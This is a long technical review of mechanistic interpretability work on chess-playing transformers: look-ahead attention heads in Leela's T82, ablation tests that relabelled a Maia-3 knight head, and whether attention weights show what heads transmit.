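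Their paper says the small network had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10% and the opponent's reply at least 50%. Cruz and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* both reuse the selection but give the limits as 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply. Anyone who wants exactly the same puzzles should check the released code.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the target square of the first move is g6 and that of the third is h4.

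Their code makes the corrupted version of a puzzle by trying a few hundred small edits, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It keeps an edit only if T82's probability for the best move drops below 10% while the small network's output hardly changes. This is meant to exclude edits that spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as a new pawn that attacks its target square.

In the example, the two inputs differ at h6, so it is unsurprising that patching that square has the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers h4 becomes important, and in the late layers g6 matters most, since the policy head computes the first move's score partly from that square. The averages over all the puzzles show the same sequence. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowers the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues also selected, for each puzzle,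 the most influential of the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the two targets. The average effect of patching it was only 0.55.

The policy head doesn't need information from h4 to score the knight's move to g6, but information at h4 still affects that score. This suggests that the network already takes the rook's later move into account.

### Cutting the piece-movement heads

Jenner and colleagues suspected that T82 uses its piece-movement heads to work out the consequences of a future move. Once the rook is on h4, the squares that matter are those it attacks, and a rook head could carry information from h4 to them.

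For a rook move from d4 to h4, the test removes every entry with h4 as the key square in all 29 hand-labelled rook heads, except the entry with d4 as the query square. Keeping that entry lets the network still consider the move itself, so it loses only information about what would follow. The test removes 63 of the 64 entries in one column of each head's attention matrix, or 1,827 entries in total, about 0.12% of the network's 1.5 million attention weights. In a clean rook head, most of the weight in that column would go to the 13 squares, apart from d4, that a rook on h4 can reach on an empty board.

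The mate puzzle illustrates the removal of attention entries, but it wasn't part of this test. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles whose best line continues after the third move, so that there were still consequences to work out. This excluded most of the 22,500 puzzles, which end at the third move.

In 60% of the tested puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Two controls had little effect:

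- Jenner and colleagues cut the entries leaving the same square in the heads for other pieces. For a rook move, those would be knight and bishop heads.
- They cut the entries leaving a random square instead of the third move's target.

The first control shows that the labels are informative. Cutting all 49 knight and bishop heads would remove more entries than cutting the rook heads, so if the labels were arbitrary, the control should do at least as much damage. The second control shows that removing a column from a few dozen heads is not enough by itself to break the network. The results were similar when Jenner and colleagues measured the value head's predicted chance of winning instead of the policy.

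### How far the result reaches

The intervention acts on a whole group of heads at once, so it is evidence for the group's role but not for each head's label. The result could be the same if ten of the 29 rook heads produced the whole effect and the other 19 merely had similar-looking maps. To test the labels separately, a researcher could cut the column in one head at a time, as Litman later did with whole heads in Maia-3. But other heads might compensate for the cut, making that head look less important than it is. A complementary test would cut the column in all 29 heads, then restore it one head at a time to see which heads bring back the best move.

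A control with unlabelled heads would also help. T82 has 282 heads that are on none of the three lists, and some of them probably carry information out of h4 too. Cutting the same column in 29 of these heads, chosen so that the total weight removed is similar, would show whether the rook heads are special or just some of many heads that carry information from that square. Jenner and colleagues expect that many heads without a piece pattern take part in look-ahead, and that piece-movement heads also have simpler uses.

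The kind of information the cut removes is harder to identify. The rook passes over e4, f4 and g4 on its way to h4, and the cut stops those squares from receiving information from h4 through the rook heads. The network may need that information to work out whether the rook can reach h4. Sparing d4 protects the most direct route, but some of the damage could still come from disrupting the third move rather than its consequences. Zeroing an entry removes all the information that travels along it, which is one reason to intervene on units smaller than heads. A simpler check would be to spare the squares between d4 and h4 as well and see how much of the effect remains.

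The 60% figure also doesn't necessarily apply to ordinary chess. The puzzles are difficult by design, T82 solves all of them, and each has a nearly forced line. In a quiet position, the network may choose a good move without considering what happens two turns later, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Even within the puzzles, the effects were generally much stronger when the first two moves landed on the same square, and the filtering had raised the share of such puzzles from 47% to 83%.

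Queens are another gap. Jenner and colleagues found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that T82 combines rook and bishop heads instead. Cutting both groups together in puzzles where a queen makes the third move would test this.

### A head that follows the line of play

Jenner and colleagues found L12H12 differently, by patching the output of each of the 360 heads in turn. This head had by far the largest average effect on the best move. They looked for a pattern in its attention only afterwards.

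The important entry has the first move's target as its query square and the third move's target as its key square. In the mate puzzle, it would carry information from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. This entry was the largest of the head's 4,096 in 29.8% of the puzzles. Zeroing it lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together.

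That 10% isn't directly comparable with the 60% for piece-movement heads, because it comes from removing only one of 1.5 million weights, while the 60% comes from removing well over a thousand, on a different selection of puzzles. Still, 10% is a remarkably large effect for a single weight.

No single piece's geometry explains this entry. No knight moves between g6 and h4 in the winning line, though the squares are a knight's move apart and someone who saw only this puzzle might take L12H12 for a knight head. In a puzzle that Cruz composed by hand, the head links g8 to f7 and c8 to d7, which are diagonal neighbours. These pairs share a place in a sequence of moves, which a reader can recognise only by knowing the sequence. An atlas would show one bright square in one of 64 boards, with nothing to mark it as the target of a future move.

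The head seems to find the pair from the contents of the two squares. Jenner and colleagues report that the dot-product part of its attention is enough to identify the third move's target, without smolgen. They also used the same kind of query-key product in a probe, a small separate model trained to read the network's internal vectors. Given the first move's target, the probe identified the third move's target 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

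The account of L12H12 holds less well in the 17% of puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares. Patching the head has much less effect in these puzzles, and zeroing the single entry does less damage than zeroing the other 4,095. Those other entries also matter more here than they do on average, which suggests that the head may be doing something else. Jenner and colleagues checked whether it was sending information to the second move's target instead, but zeroing that entry had an even smaller effect.

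### Looking up to seven moves ahead

Cruz investigated this difference in the same network by sorting puzzles according to which moves share a target square. Each digit in a puzzle's label stands for one move, and moves with the same digit land on the same square. The mate puzzle belongs to set 112 because the knight's move and the pawn's capture both land on g6, while the rook goes elsewhere. When Cruz patched each head separately, the results differed among the four kinds of three-move puzzle.

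| Set | What happens | Heads with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands on the first move's target | L12H12, with a mean fall of 0.73 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The third move lands on the reply's target | None |
| 123 | The moves land on three different squares | None |

L12H12 would look like the main look-ahead head to someone who studied only set 112, but it might go unnoticed in set 123 alone.

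To test longer lines, Cruz used the five-move puzzles among the original 22,000 or so, and about 2,200 new puzzles of exactly seven moves. Patching the fifth move's target had some effect in most sets of five-move puzzles. The effect was strongest in set 11223, where the opponent's first two replies each land on the square the player just moved to, and barely visible in set 11233. Patching the seventh move's target usually had a small effect, and a probe could identify that target only slightly better in T82 than in a random network. Seven moves looks close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, and the evidence for the seventh move is much weaker than for the third.

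L12H12 also links later moves to earlier ones in some of these lines, for example the fifth to the first in set 11223. In other sets, another head, L12H17, does much of this linking instead. Cruz found that L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate and L12H17 in lines that don't.

Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which T82 divides its probability almost evenly between two first moves. Patching the third move's target in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is what we would expect if the network compares the two lines, a possibility Jenner and colleagues had not tested. However, the published results come from sets of only 36 to 111 puzzles, and Cruz says that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

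The study adds little about piece-movement heads, because Cruz doesn't ablate them as a group and reports no findings about a particular rook, bishop or knight head. The results for sets 122 and 123 still suggest two possible explanations. If no single head matters much in a puzzle that the network solves, the computation may be spread over many heads, which only a group ablation would reveal, or it may happen mostly in the MLPs. Repeating the piece-movement ablation separately for each of Cruz's sets would help to decide between these explanations.

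### When the network finds the move and drops it

Jenner and colleagues experimented only on puzzles that T82 gets right. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles that T82 gets wrong after apparently finding the answer. To get a provisional policy for each layer, the researchers switched off all later layers and fed the remaining output to the policy head. In these "forgotten" puzzles, the correct move is the first choice at some intermediate layer but not at the end.

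The look-ahead mechanism still seems to work in forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square still matters in the middle layers, and a probe can identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers also repeated the L12H12 ablation with better controls. They chose 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed clear signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer. They then counted how often each ablation removed the correct move from first place at that layer.

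| Entries removed | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| Third target to first target in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third target to first target in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

The comparison with the largest other entry rules out the possibility that removing any large weight would do similar damage. The two-head result shows that L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, so cutting one head alone understates how much the network relies on this link. The same could easily be true of the piece-movement heads.

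In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move is still the network's first choice after the last attention sublayer, so the final MLP must displace it. No attention map could show this, because the MLP works on each square separately. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network plays a quiet move instead of a forcing one.

The researchers suspected a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they shifted the residual stream after the second-to-last layer in a direction that made the policy give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 it had previously solved. Random shifts helped much less. This is good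 evidence that something like a safety preference overrides the answer, although the measure of threats comes from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8, and may not match anything that T82 represents.

In one forgotten mate in two, cutting the L12H12 entry lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The entry supported that move, but the network would have played a different one either way. An ablation can therefore show that a head contributes to a move's score without showing that it determines which move the network plays. The study did not repeat the piece-movement ablation on such puzzles, so nobody knows whether the piece-movement heads are equally active in positions that T82 gets wrong.

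## How further tests relabelled a knight-patterned head

In a 2026 series of posts, Litman tests a single head, the knight-patterned layer 5 head 5 (l5h5) of the 5M Maia-3, whereas the ablations in T82 covered groups of heads. Later tests in the series didn't support the initial impression that l5h5 detects knight forks.

### Why it looked like a fork detector

Litman collected 500 knight forks from human games on Lichess. In each one, a knight attacks the enemy king and queen without capturing anything, and the opponent can't take the knight. Litman applied the policy head to the residual stream at 18 points between input and output, a technique called the logit lens, and recorded where the forking move's logit first passed 2.5. In about 92% of cases, this happened right after the attention sublayer of layer 5.

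Litman next checked whether that layer had anything to do with forks. Only 18% of the second-best moves in the same positions began to score highly there, which suggested that the layer wasn't raising the scores of good moves in general. Litman also edited the positions so that the knight attacked only one target or neither. With the queen removed, so that the knight only gave check, about 70% of the moves still crossed the threshold at layer 5. With the king relocated, so that the knight only attacked the queen, 32% did, and with neither target, 6% did. Only 34% of the check-only moves were still the network's first choice, so the high scores didn't simply reflect the best move. At this stage, Litman tentatively described layer 5 as resolving forcing moves, which demand an immediate answer, with forks as the clearest example.

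The next step was to remove the layer's heads one at a time. This is easy to get wrong because the most convenient place to intervene in the software comes after the layer has mixed the outputs of all its heads, and zeroing numbers there damages every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this method with the correct one on a small copying task. The two methods' estimates of each head's effect are almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads don't overlap. Litman avoided the problem by computing each head's contribution from the layer's weights.

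Removing l5h5 lowered the fork's logit by 2.78 on average over 100 forks, while removing any other head in the layer changed it by at most 0.14. If the other moves' logits stay the same, a drop of 2.78 takes a move's probability from 90% to 36%. An earlier post in the series gives the average as 2.94, with a standard deviation of 1.27 between positions, so a different sample of forks could easily explain the difference. Removing l5h5 also knocked the fork out of first place in 62 of the 100 positions, while removing any other single head in the layer did so in at most 11. In a sweep of the whole network on 300 forks, l5h5 again had by far the largest effect. Litman used this result as the example of what chessformer_lens can find when he announced the library.

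The ablation is strong evidence that l5h5 matters for these forks. But as Litman pointed out, every move studied was a knight move. The result would have been the same whether the head was for forks, forcing moves or knight moves.

### The tests that changed the label

Litman reports each effect as the move's logit with the head removed minus its logit in the intact network, so a negative number means the head was raising the move's logit.

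| Moves tested | Sample | Average change when l5h5 is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Knight forks of king and queen | 100 | −2.78 |
| Pawn forks of king and queen | 250 | +0.10 |
| Empty knight attacks on a queen | 400 | +0.56 |
| Empty knight attacks on a rook | 400 | +0.13 |
| Empty knight attacks on a bishop | 400 | −0.01 |
| Empty knight attacks on a pawn | 400 | −0.11 |
| Good attacking knight moves | not stated | −0.67 |
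| Good quiet knight moves | not stated | −0.30 |
| Bad attacking knight moves | not stated | +0.27 |
| Bad quiet knight moves | not stated | +0.78 |

The pawn forks test the same tactic with a different piece. Removing l5h5 had almost no effect on them, which rules out the head being a general fork detector. This result also counts against it being a head for forcing moves, because a pawn that attacks the king forces a reply just as a knight does. In a separate sweep of every head on 300 pawn forks, no single head stood out.

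The pawn test doesn't rule out a detector of *knight* forks, which should ignore pawns. But the head also affects knight moves that fork nothing, which is evidence against that label. In one position, a knight moves to a strong central square and also attacks the queen, and removing the head lowers that move's logit by 1.13. Removing it also lowers the logits of good quiet moves, which create no new attack, by 0.30 on average. The head still affects forks about four times as much as other good attacking moves.

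The empty attacks (Litman calls them hollow) are non-forcing moves against a target that is defended or not worth taking. For these moves, the head lowers the score more for more valuable targets. The standard errors are 0.02 or 0.03, and neighbouring piece types differ by at least 2.8 standard errors, so the order is probably real. Litman concludes that the head rewards real threats and penalises empty ones according to the target's value.

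That conclusion depends on what counts as an empty attack, and the definitions are hard to reconcile. In the test of good and bad moves, an attack counts as real if the target is undefended or worth more than the attacker. Queens and rooks are worth more than knights, so by that rule a knight's attack on either is never empty. The 400 "empty" attacks on queens must be empty for some other reason, for example because the opponent can take the knight. If so, the head may be lowering the score of moves that lose a knight, and the target's value may matter only because it affects which moves ended up in the sample. Litman found these moves by searching through games rather than editing positions, so the four groups can differ in other ways too.

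For the last four rows, a good move is one that the network ranks first. A bad move ranks eleventh or lower and has a probability of at most 2%. Litman left out captures, promotions, checks and blunders, so the bad moves are unattractive but not disastrous. A typical bad quiet move takes a knight off a strong central square for no reason. The head lowers the scores of bad quiet moves nearly three times as much as those of bad attacking moves.

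Litman now calls the head a "knight move auditor", meaning that it grades knight moves by the threat they create and mainly suppresses pointless ones. This label fits the whole table much better than "fork detector".

### What the new label leaves untested

"Mainly" is the least supported word in the label. The effect on pointless moves (0.78) is only 0.11 larger than the effect on good attacking moves (0.67), and the standard error of that difference is about 0.07. Both effects are small next to the effect on forks. Removing the head would also raise a pointless move with a probability of 2% to only about 4%, which would hardly ever change the move that the network prefers. The case for suppression is that most positions offer many pointless knight moves and few good attacks. Ten pointless moves with a probability of 0.5% each would together go from 5% to about 10% without the head. Averaging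 the head's effect over every legal knight move in a random set of positions would show whether it suppresses more than it supports.

A bigger problem is that the network being tested also decides which moves are good and bad. A move's rank already includes whatever l5h5 added to its logit, so moves that the head happened to raise are more likely to count as good. Suppose a head's contributions to knight moves had nothing to do with their quality. If the contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma_h$ and the complete logits have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then under a normal distribution, moves that lie $z$ standard deviations above the average have received on average

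$$z\,\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma}$$

more from the head than a typical move. With $\sigma_h=1$, $\sigma=3$ and $z=1.5$, that is 0.5 logits of apparent support for good moves, and the same amount of apparent suppression for moves equally far below the average. Both are about the size of the measured effects. The selection wouldn't by itself explain why quiet and attacking moves differ, so that part of the finding is safer. An outside engine such as Stockfish could label the moves instead, which would remove the problem.

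Whether a head appears to support or suppress moves also depends on how the experimenter removes it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in language models, distinguishes zero ablation, which deletes a head's whole output, from mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average. Only zero ablation removes the part of the output that is the same for every input. If l5h5 lowered all knight moves by the same 0.3, mean ablation would leave that constant part in place. The effect on pointless moves would then change to about +0.48 and the effect on good attacking moves to −0.97, so the head would appear mainly to support good moves. Mean ablation isn't automatically better, though. In that study, it lowered benchmark scores from about 60 to about 50 for two quite different groups of heads, so it barely distinguished them.

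A head that lowers a score may also be reacting to earlier heads rather than evaluating the move itself. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes heads in the small language model GPT-2 Small that act against a word which earlier heads have promoted. When the researchers changed the signal from those earlier heads, the suppressing heads no longer attended more to that word than to its rival. Similarly, earlier layers in Maia-3 could raise the scores of knight moves in general, and l5h5 might then undo some of the increase where nothing justifies it. Measuring l5h5's effect on pointless moves after removing the earlier heads would show how much it depends on them.

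Every fork in the sample also gives check, and the test of good and bad moves excludes checks, so we don't know how much of the 2.78 comes from the fork and how much from the check. Litman's logit-lens experiment already used versions of the forks with the queen removed or the king relocated. Removing l5h5 in those versions would measure each part separately.

Litman also calls the head exclusive to knights, but the published numbers for other pieces cover only pawn forks. It would be fairer to test that claim on good and pointless moves by bishops, rooks and queens. All of these experiments also use the smallest Maia-3 at a high rating. A network that imitates a weak player has to predict more pointless moves, so the head might suppress them less at a rating of 700, or not at all.

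### The bishop-shaped warning

Removing l5h5 removes its GAB and its dot-product attention together, and Litman says no test has yet separated their effects. The shape of the head's GAB pattern seems to support the knight label, but the head could depend on that pattern for everything it does or for none of it.

The bishop-shaped GAB pattern in Litman's final post has no relation to where bishop moves become decodable under the logit lens. This is a reason not to assume that l5h5's knight pattern is linked to knight forks, though the link was natural to draw because the pattern and the first high scores for knight forks appeared in the same layer.

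Litman mentions this result in one sentence, without naming the head or giving measurements, so it is a warning rather than a worked counterexample. It also doesn't prove that the bishop pattern is useless, because a head can prepare information that only later layers turn into a move score, and the logit lens would miss it until then. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) has better evidence for a similar point in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in that model's first layer concentrate their attention equally strongly, but only one of them has a large effect there when removed.

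For l5h5, the experiment would flatten its GAB table, so that every pair of squares gets the same bias, and leave its dot-product attention unchanged. If the forks then lost about 2.8 logits, the head would need its geometric part. A second version could shuffle the knight-square biases among the other squares in each row. This would better test whether the *knight* pattern matters, because it would keep the sizes of the biases and change only which squares they apply to.

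### Three heads in a larger network

In a September 2026 paper on the 23M Maia-3, Litman studies how the rating given to the network affects its heads. The 23M network's L5H2 and the 5M network's l5h5 are both in layer 5, but the networks were trained separately, so the "auditor" label doesn't carry over from one head to the other.

Litman removed each of the 128 heads at 19 ratings, from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100, and measured the effect on forks by pawns, knights, bishops and rooks. To summarise the 128 effects at one rating, the paper uses a centre of mass, the average layer of the heads weighted by the size of their effects. Suppose only two heads matter, with effects of 0.6 in layer 2 and 0.3 in layer 5. The centre of mass is then

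$$\frac{0.6\times2+0.3\times5}{0.6+0.3}=3.0$$

If the effect in layer 5 grows sixfold to 1.8 and the effect in layer 2 stays the same, the centre moves to 4.25. The layer 2 head's share of the total effect falls from 67% to 25%.

The real network behaves in much the same way. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the centre of mass for knight forks moves 0.88 layers deeper, compared with 0.52 to 0.55 for the other three pieces. It moves deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. More than half of the shift for knights comes between 700 and 1100, so the change is fastest among weak players.

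The network's growing confidence in forks at higher ratings does not seem to explain why they depend more on deep layers. Litman found the same shift in moves that become less likely. The best alternative to the fork falls from a probability of about 14% to between 6% and 9%, but its centre of mass still moves 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Blunders move deeper as well. The logit lens, which involves no ablation, shows the same pattern, with forks reaching 75% of their final logit in later layers at higher ratings.

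Litman also suggests that a knight fork may be more than the sum of its parts, because its shift (0.86 in the sample for this test) is larger than the sum of the shifts for a check alone (0.40) and an attack on the queen alone (0.34). This comparison doesn't quite work, because a centre of mass is an average, and shifts in averages can't simply be added. If a fork's effects were a fixed mixture of two sets of effects that each moved 0.4 layers deeper, the mixture would also move 0.4 layers, not 0.8.

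L2H8 has the largest effect on forks at a rating of 700. Its contribution stays between about 0.5 and 0.75 logits for every piece and rating, so its share falls as other heads contribute more. L5H2 and L7H12 contribute little to knight forks at 700, but their contributions grow four- to eightfold, and at 2500 they make up 30% of the total effect. Litman tentatively suggests that L2H8 computes something simple that every kind of fork uses, such as where the forkable pieces are, and that deeper heads do more specialised work at higher ratings.

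The ablations show that these heads affect the scores of forks, and how strongly at each rating, but not what the heads compute. The 30% is a share of effects measured one head at a time, not 30% of the fork's score. Removing L2H8 changes the input to L5H2 and L7H12, so the three effects can overlap. *Causal Head Gating*, which studies language models, finds that a head's role often depends on the other heads. Removing the three heads singly, in pairs and all together would show how much of the 30% is independent.

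The growth could come from a change in where these heads attend, in what they pass on, or in how later layers use it. An experimenter could insert L5H2's attention weights from a run at 700 into a run at 2500. If the head's effect stayed large, the growth wouldn't come from its attention pattern.

Research on Maia-2 gives some reason to look at how later layers use information. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, at 11 rating levels. The probes' accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly varied with rating. They then selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one, and retrained only its final layer. Accuracy in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the model already had much of the information needed for the better move before that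 layer. Maia-2 has only two transformer layers and its tokens aren't squares, so these results can't confirm the explanation for Maia-3. They do suggest testing whether a probe can find forks in Maia-3 at 700 before concluding that the weak setting fails to compute them.

### What the single atlas adds

Litman's atlases suggest what the three heads might compute, which the ablations can't show. But one position supports some parts of the descriptions much better than others.

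The best supported claim about L5H2 is that it has a knight pattern. The pattern appears around query squares all over the board, so it is unlikely to come from the arrangement of a few pieces. The atlas gives much weaker support to the claim that the strongest weights run from a valuable piece to squares where a knight would fork it. Every such square is a knight's move from the valuable piece, so any head with a knight pattern would give it some weight. A useful test would compare the weight on forking squares with the weight on the other knight squares in the same attention row, over many positions.

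Even if that comparison came out as Litman expects, the direction of attention would still need explaining. The valuable piece's square receives information from the forking square, but the policy head scores the fork from the squares where the knight starts and lands. Information that arrives at the valuable piece's square in layer 5 would have to reach one of those two squares through attention in layer 6 or 7 to affect the score. The ablation removed all 4,096 entries of L5H2 at once, so it doesn't show whether the entries between forking squares and their targets matter. Zeroing only those entries could show this.

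The evidence for the description of L2H8 is weaker. A head that attended to valuable pieces anywhere would give the same picture if those pieces happened to be diagonally near each other. The ablations also cast doubt on the diagonal part. L2H8 contributes about as much to pawn forks as to other forks, even though the two pieces a pawn forks are two files apart on the same rank and so never share a diagonal. Moving one of the valuable pieces off the diagonal and redrawing the atlas would quickly test whether the diagonal matters.

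L5H2 and the more diffuse L7H12 have not yet gone through the tests that changed l5h5's label, such as those with empty threats and pointless knight moves. Litman's questions for future work include what these deeper heads compute.

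## Why attention weights do not show what a head transmits

Litman's atlas of L5H2 and the ablation of that head leave open what its output contains. That depends on the value vectors, which a map leaves out, and on an output matrix $W^O$, which turns them into an update for the residual stream. Together with the value matrix $W^V$, it gives the vector that key square $j$ has to offer:

$$\mathbf{u}_j=\mathbf{x}_jW^VW^O$$

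The head's update for query square $i$ is then

$$\mathbf{o}_i=\sum_{j=1}^{64}\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

Two heads with identical atlases can therefore transmit different information. One might pass on the type of piece on each key square, while the other might pass on whether that piece has a defender.

### A large weight with a small contribution

Suppose a head's row for d4 gives 75% of the weight to f5 and 25% to c6, so f5 is three times as bright on the map. If the vector from f5 has length 0.4 and the vector from c6 has length 4, their lengths after weighting are 0.3 and 1.0. The dimmer square, c6, therefore contributes more than three times as much as f5.

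Direction matters too, because vectors that point in opposite directions partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors in one measure:

$$c_{ij}=\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|\mathbf{u}_j\|}{\|\mathbf{o}_i\|}\,\cos(\mathbf{o}_i,\mathbf{u}_j)$$

For each query square, the values sum to 1, but unlike attention weights they can be negative. In the example, they depend on the angle between the two vectors.

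| Directions of the two vectors | Length of the output | Contribution of f5 | Contribution of c6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1.30 | 23% | 77% |
| At right angles | 1.04 | 8% | 92% |
| Opposite | 0.70 | −43% | 143% |

The attention map is the same in every row of this table.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models. They deleted the value vectors of the tokens each measure ranked highest and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Deleting the tokens with the largest contribution weights did the most damage at every removal rate they tried, and raw attention weights performed worst.

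How misleading the weights are depends on how much the vectors vary in length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured this in the language model BERT in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. The length typically varied by about 22% around a head's average. Variation of that size in a chess model would rarely make a heavily weighted square unimportant. But BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, received very large weights and still contributed little, because its vectors tended to be shortest where the weights were largest (a rank correlation of −0.69).

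This check would be easy to do for chess. GAB changes only the attention logits, so in BT4 and Maia-3 the vector $\mathbf{u}_j$ is the same for every query square. One extra board showing the lengths of the 64 vectors, printed beside a head's atlas, would show which bright squares transmit little. CF-240M would need a board for each query square, because it also adds a position vector to the value for each pair of squares.

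### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that the weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could lead to the same prediction.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result but not the conclusion drawn from the second. They argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

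Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the attention weights to be uniform. The score of a news topic classifier (F1, where 1 is perfect) barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights contributed little on that task. The score of a model trained to detect diabetes diagnoses in hospital records fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753, compared with 0.404 for uniform weights and 0.503 for weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. On a similar task about anemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals. Learned weights can therefore contain information about which words matter, but how much depends on the task.

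The dispute was mainly about small recurrent networks with a single attention layer, so neither side's results carry over directly to a chess transformer with hundreds of heads. More recent work has shifted from comparing weights to intervening on them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, traces this shift partly to the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, as a knight-shaped map would convince a chess player, while a faithful one reflects what the model computes.

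*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the question to models that generate text. The researchers confirmed that their intervention had moved 16 to 24% of the attention before testing whether the model's behaviour changed as predicted. Without the first check, an unchanged output might mean only that the intervention had failed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain why a head attends where it does through interactions between features, which are interpretable directions in the model's internal vectors.

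### Squares that attract many heads

A square's token may also come to represent more than its own square. Monroe and colleagues argue that using squares as tokens lets each token specialise in its square and makes attention directly attributable to the board. The weights certainly show which squares a head attends to, but it is less clear that the information it takes from the b4 token is about b4.

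The Lc0 developers describe a pattern in BT4's later layers that no piece's moves would explain. In around half of the heads in layer 12, squares attend to b2, b4 and a3. The developers suggest that these three squares may form a "global information bottleneck", which stores information about the whole board and relays it to other squares. If they are right, a bright b4 square on the attention map could mean that the query square is receiving something like a material count.

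Image transformers, whose tokens are small patches of a picture, provide a good precedent. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large model, DINOv2, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outliers appeared mostly in plain background areas, where patches look like their neighbours. A simple classifier could recover a patch's position from 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. But the outliers were much more useful for identifying the whole picture. A classifier given a single token could name the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1% of the time if the token was an outlier and 17.1% if it was normal. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they added a few spare tokens, called registers, the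 outliers disappeared.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced much of this in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, but found two exceptions. In a smaller DINOv2, a patch could dominate the attention map without having an unusually long vector. In one transformer that processes images at several resolutions, identifying the picture from outlier tokens was less accurate than from normal tokens (63.5% against 69.3%). So we can't conclude that b2, b4 and a3 store global information from the attention they receive alone.

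They could also be places to put attention that a head doesn't need. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add still has to attend somewhere. It can avoid changing the query square by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. In this head, the start-of-text token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so attention to the start token adds almost nothing to the output. The Leela networks have no start token or registers, so an idle head would have to use a board square.

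An attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention from many queries, can either let a head do nothing or broadcast information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show how to tell these cases apart. An idle sink should have a very short value vector, while a broadcasting sink should have one of ordinary length and cause the head to add nearly the same vector to every token. The researchers found both types in the largest DINOv2 model, with idle sinks mainly in early and middle layers and broadcasting sinks in deeper ones. Interventions supported the distinction. Setting an idle sink's value to zero made little difference, but removing the attention to it was disruptive because the weight then went to tokens that carried information.

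BT4's layer 12 is deep, which slightly favours broadcasting, but the comparison is loose. The lengths of the value vectors at b2, b4 and a3 would be more informative. The experimenter should also measure the sum of the weighted vectors, because three long vectors can cancel. Setting all three value vectors to zero in layer 12 would show whether the rest of the network uses them.

To find out what the squares store, a researcher could train probes on the token for b4 just before layer 12. One probe would identify the piece on b4, and another would estimate the total material on the board. Comparing the results with those for an ordinary square would show whether the b4 token stores less local information and more global information. It probably can't lose as much local information as an image patch does, because the policy head uses the final vector of b4 to score every move that starts or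 ends there.

If the squares are special, the cause may lie outside attention. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outlier patches in image models to a small set of neurons. Positions with Black to move would also help test whether the network always uses the same three tokens. BT4 flips its token order for Black, so if it does, the bright squares on the diagram should become b7, b5 and a6.

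### Splitting attention into Lorsa features

The methods so far treat each head as the unit of analysis, but He, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that this is often the wrong choice. A head may do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads, which they call attention superposition. In the language model Pythia-160M, for instance, they found a unit split almost equally between two heads that predicts the word "you" from its earlier uses. About a quarter of the units they extracted were spread over more than one head.

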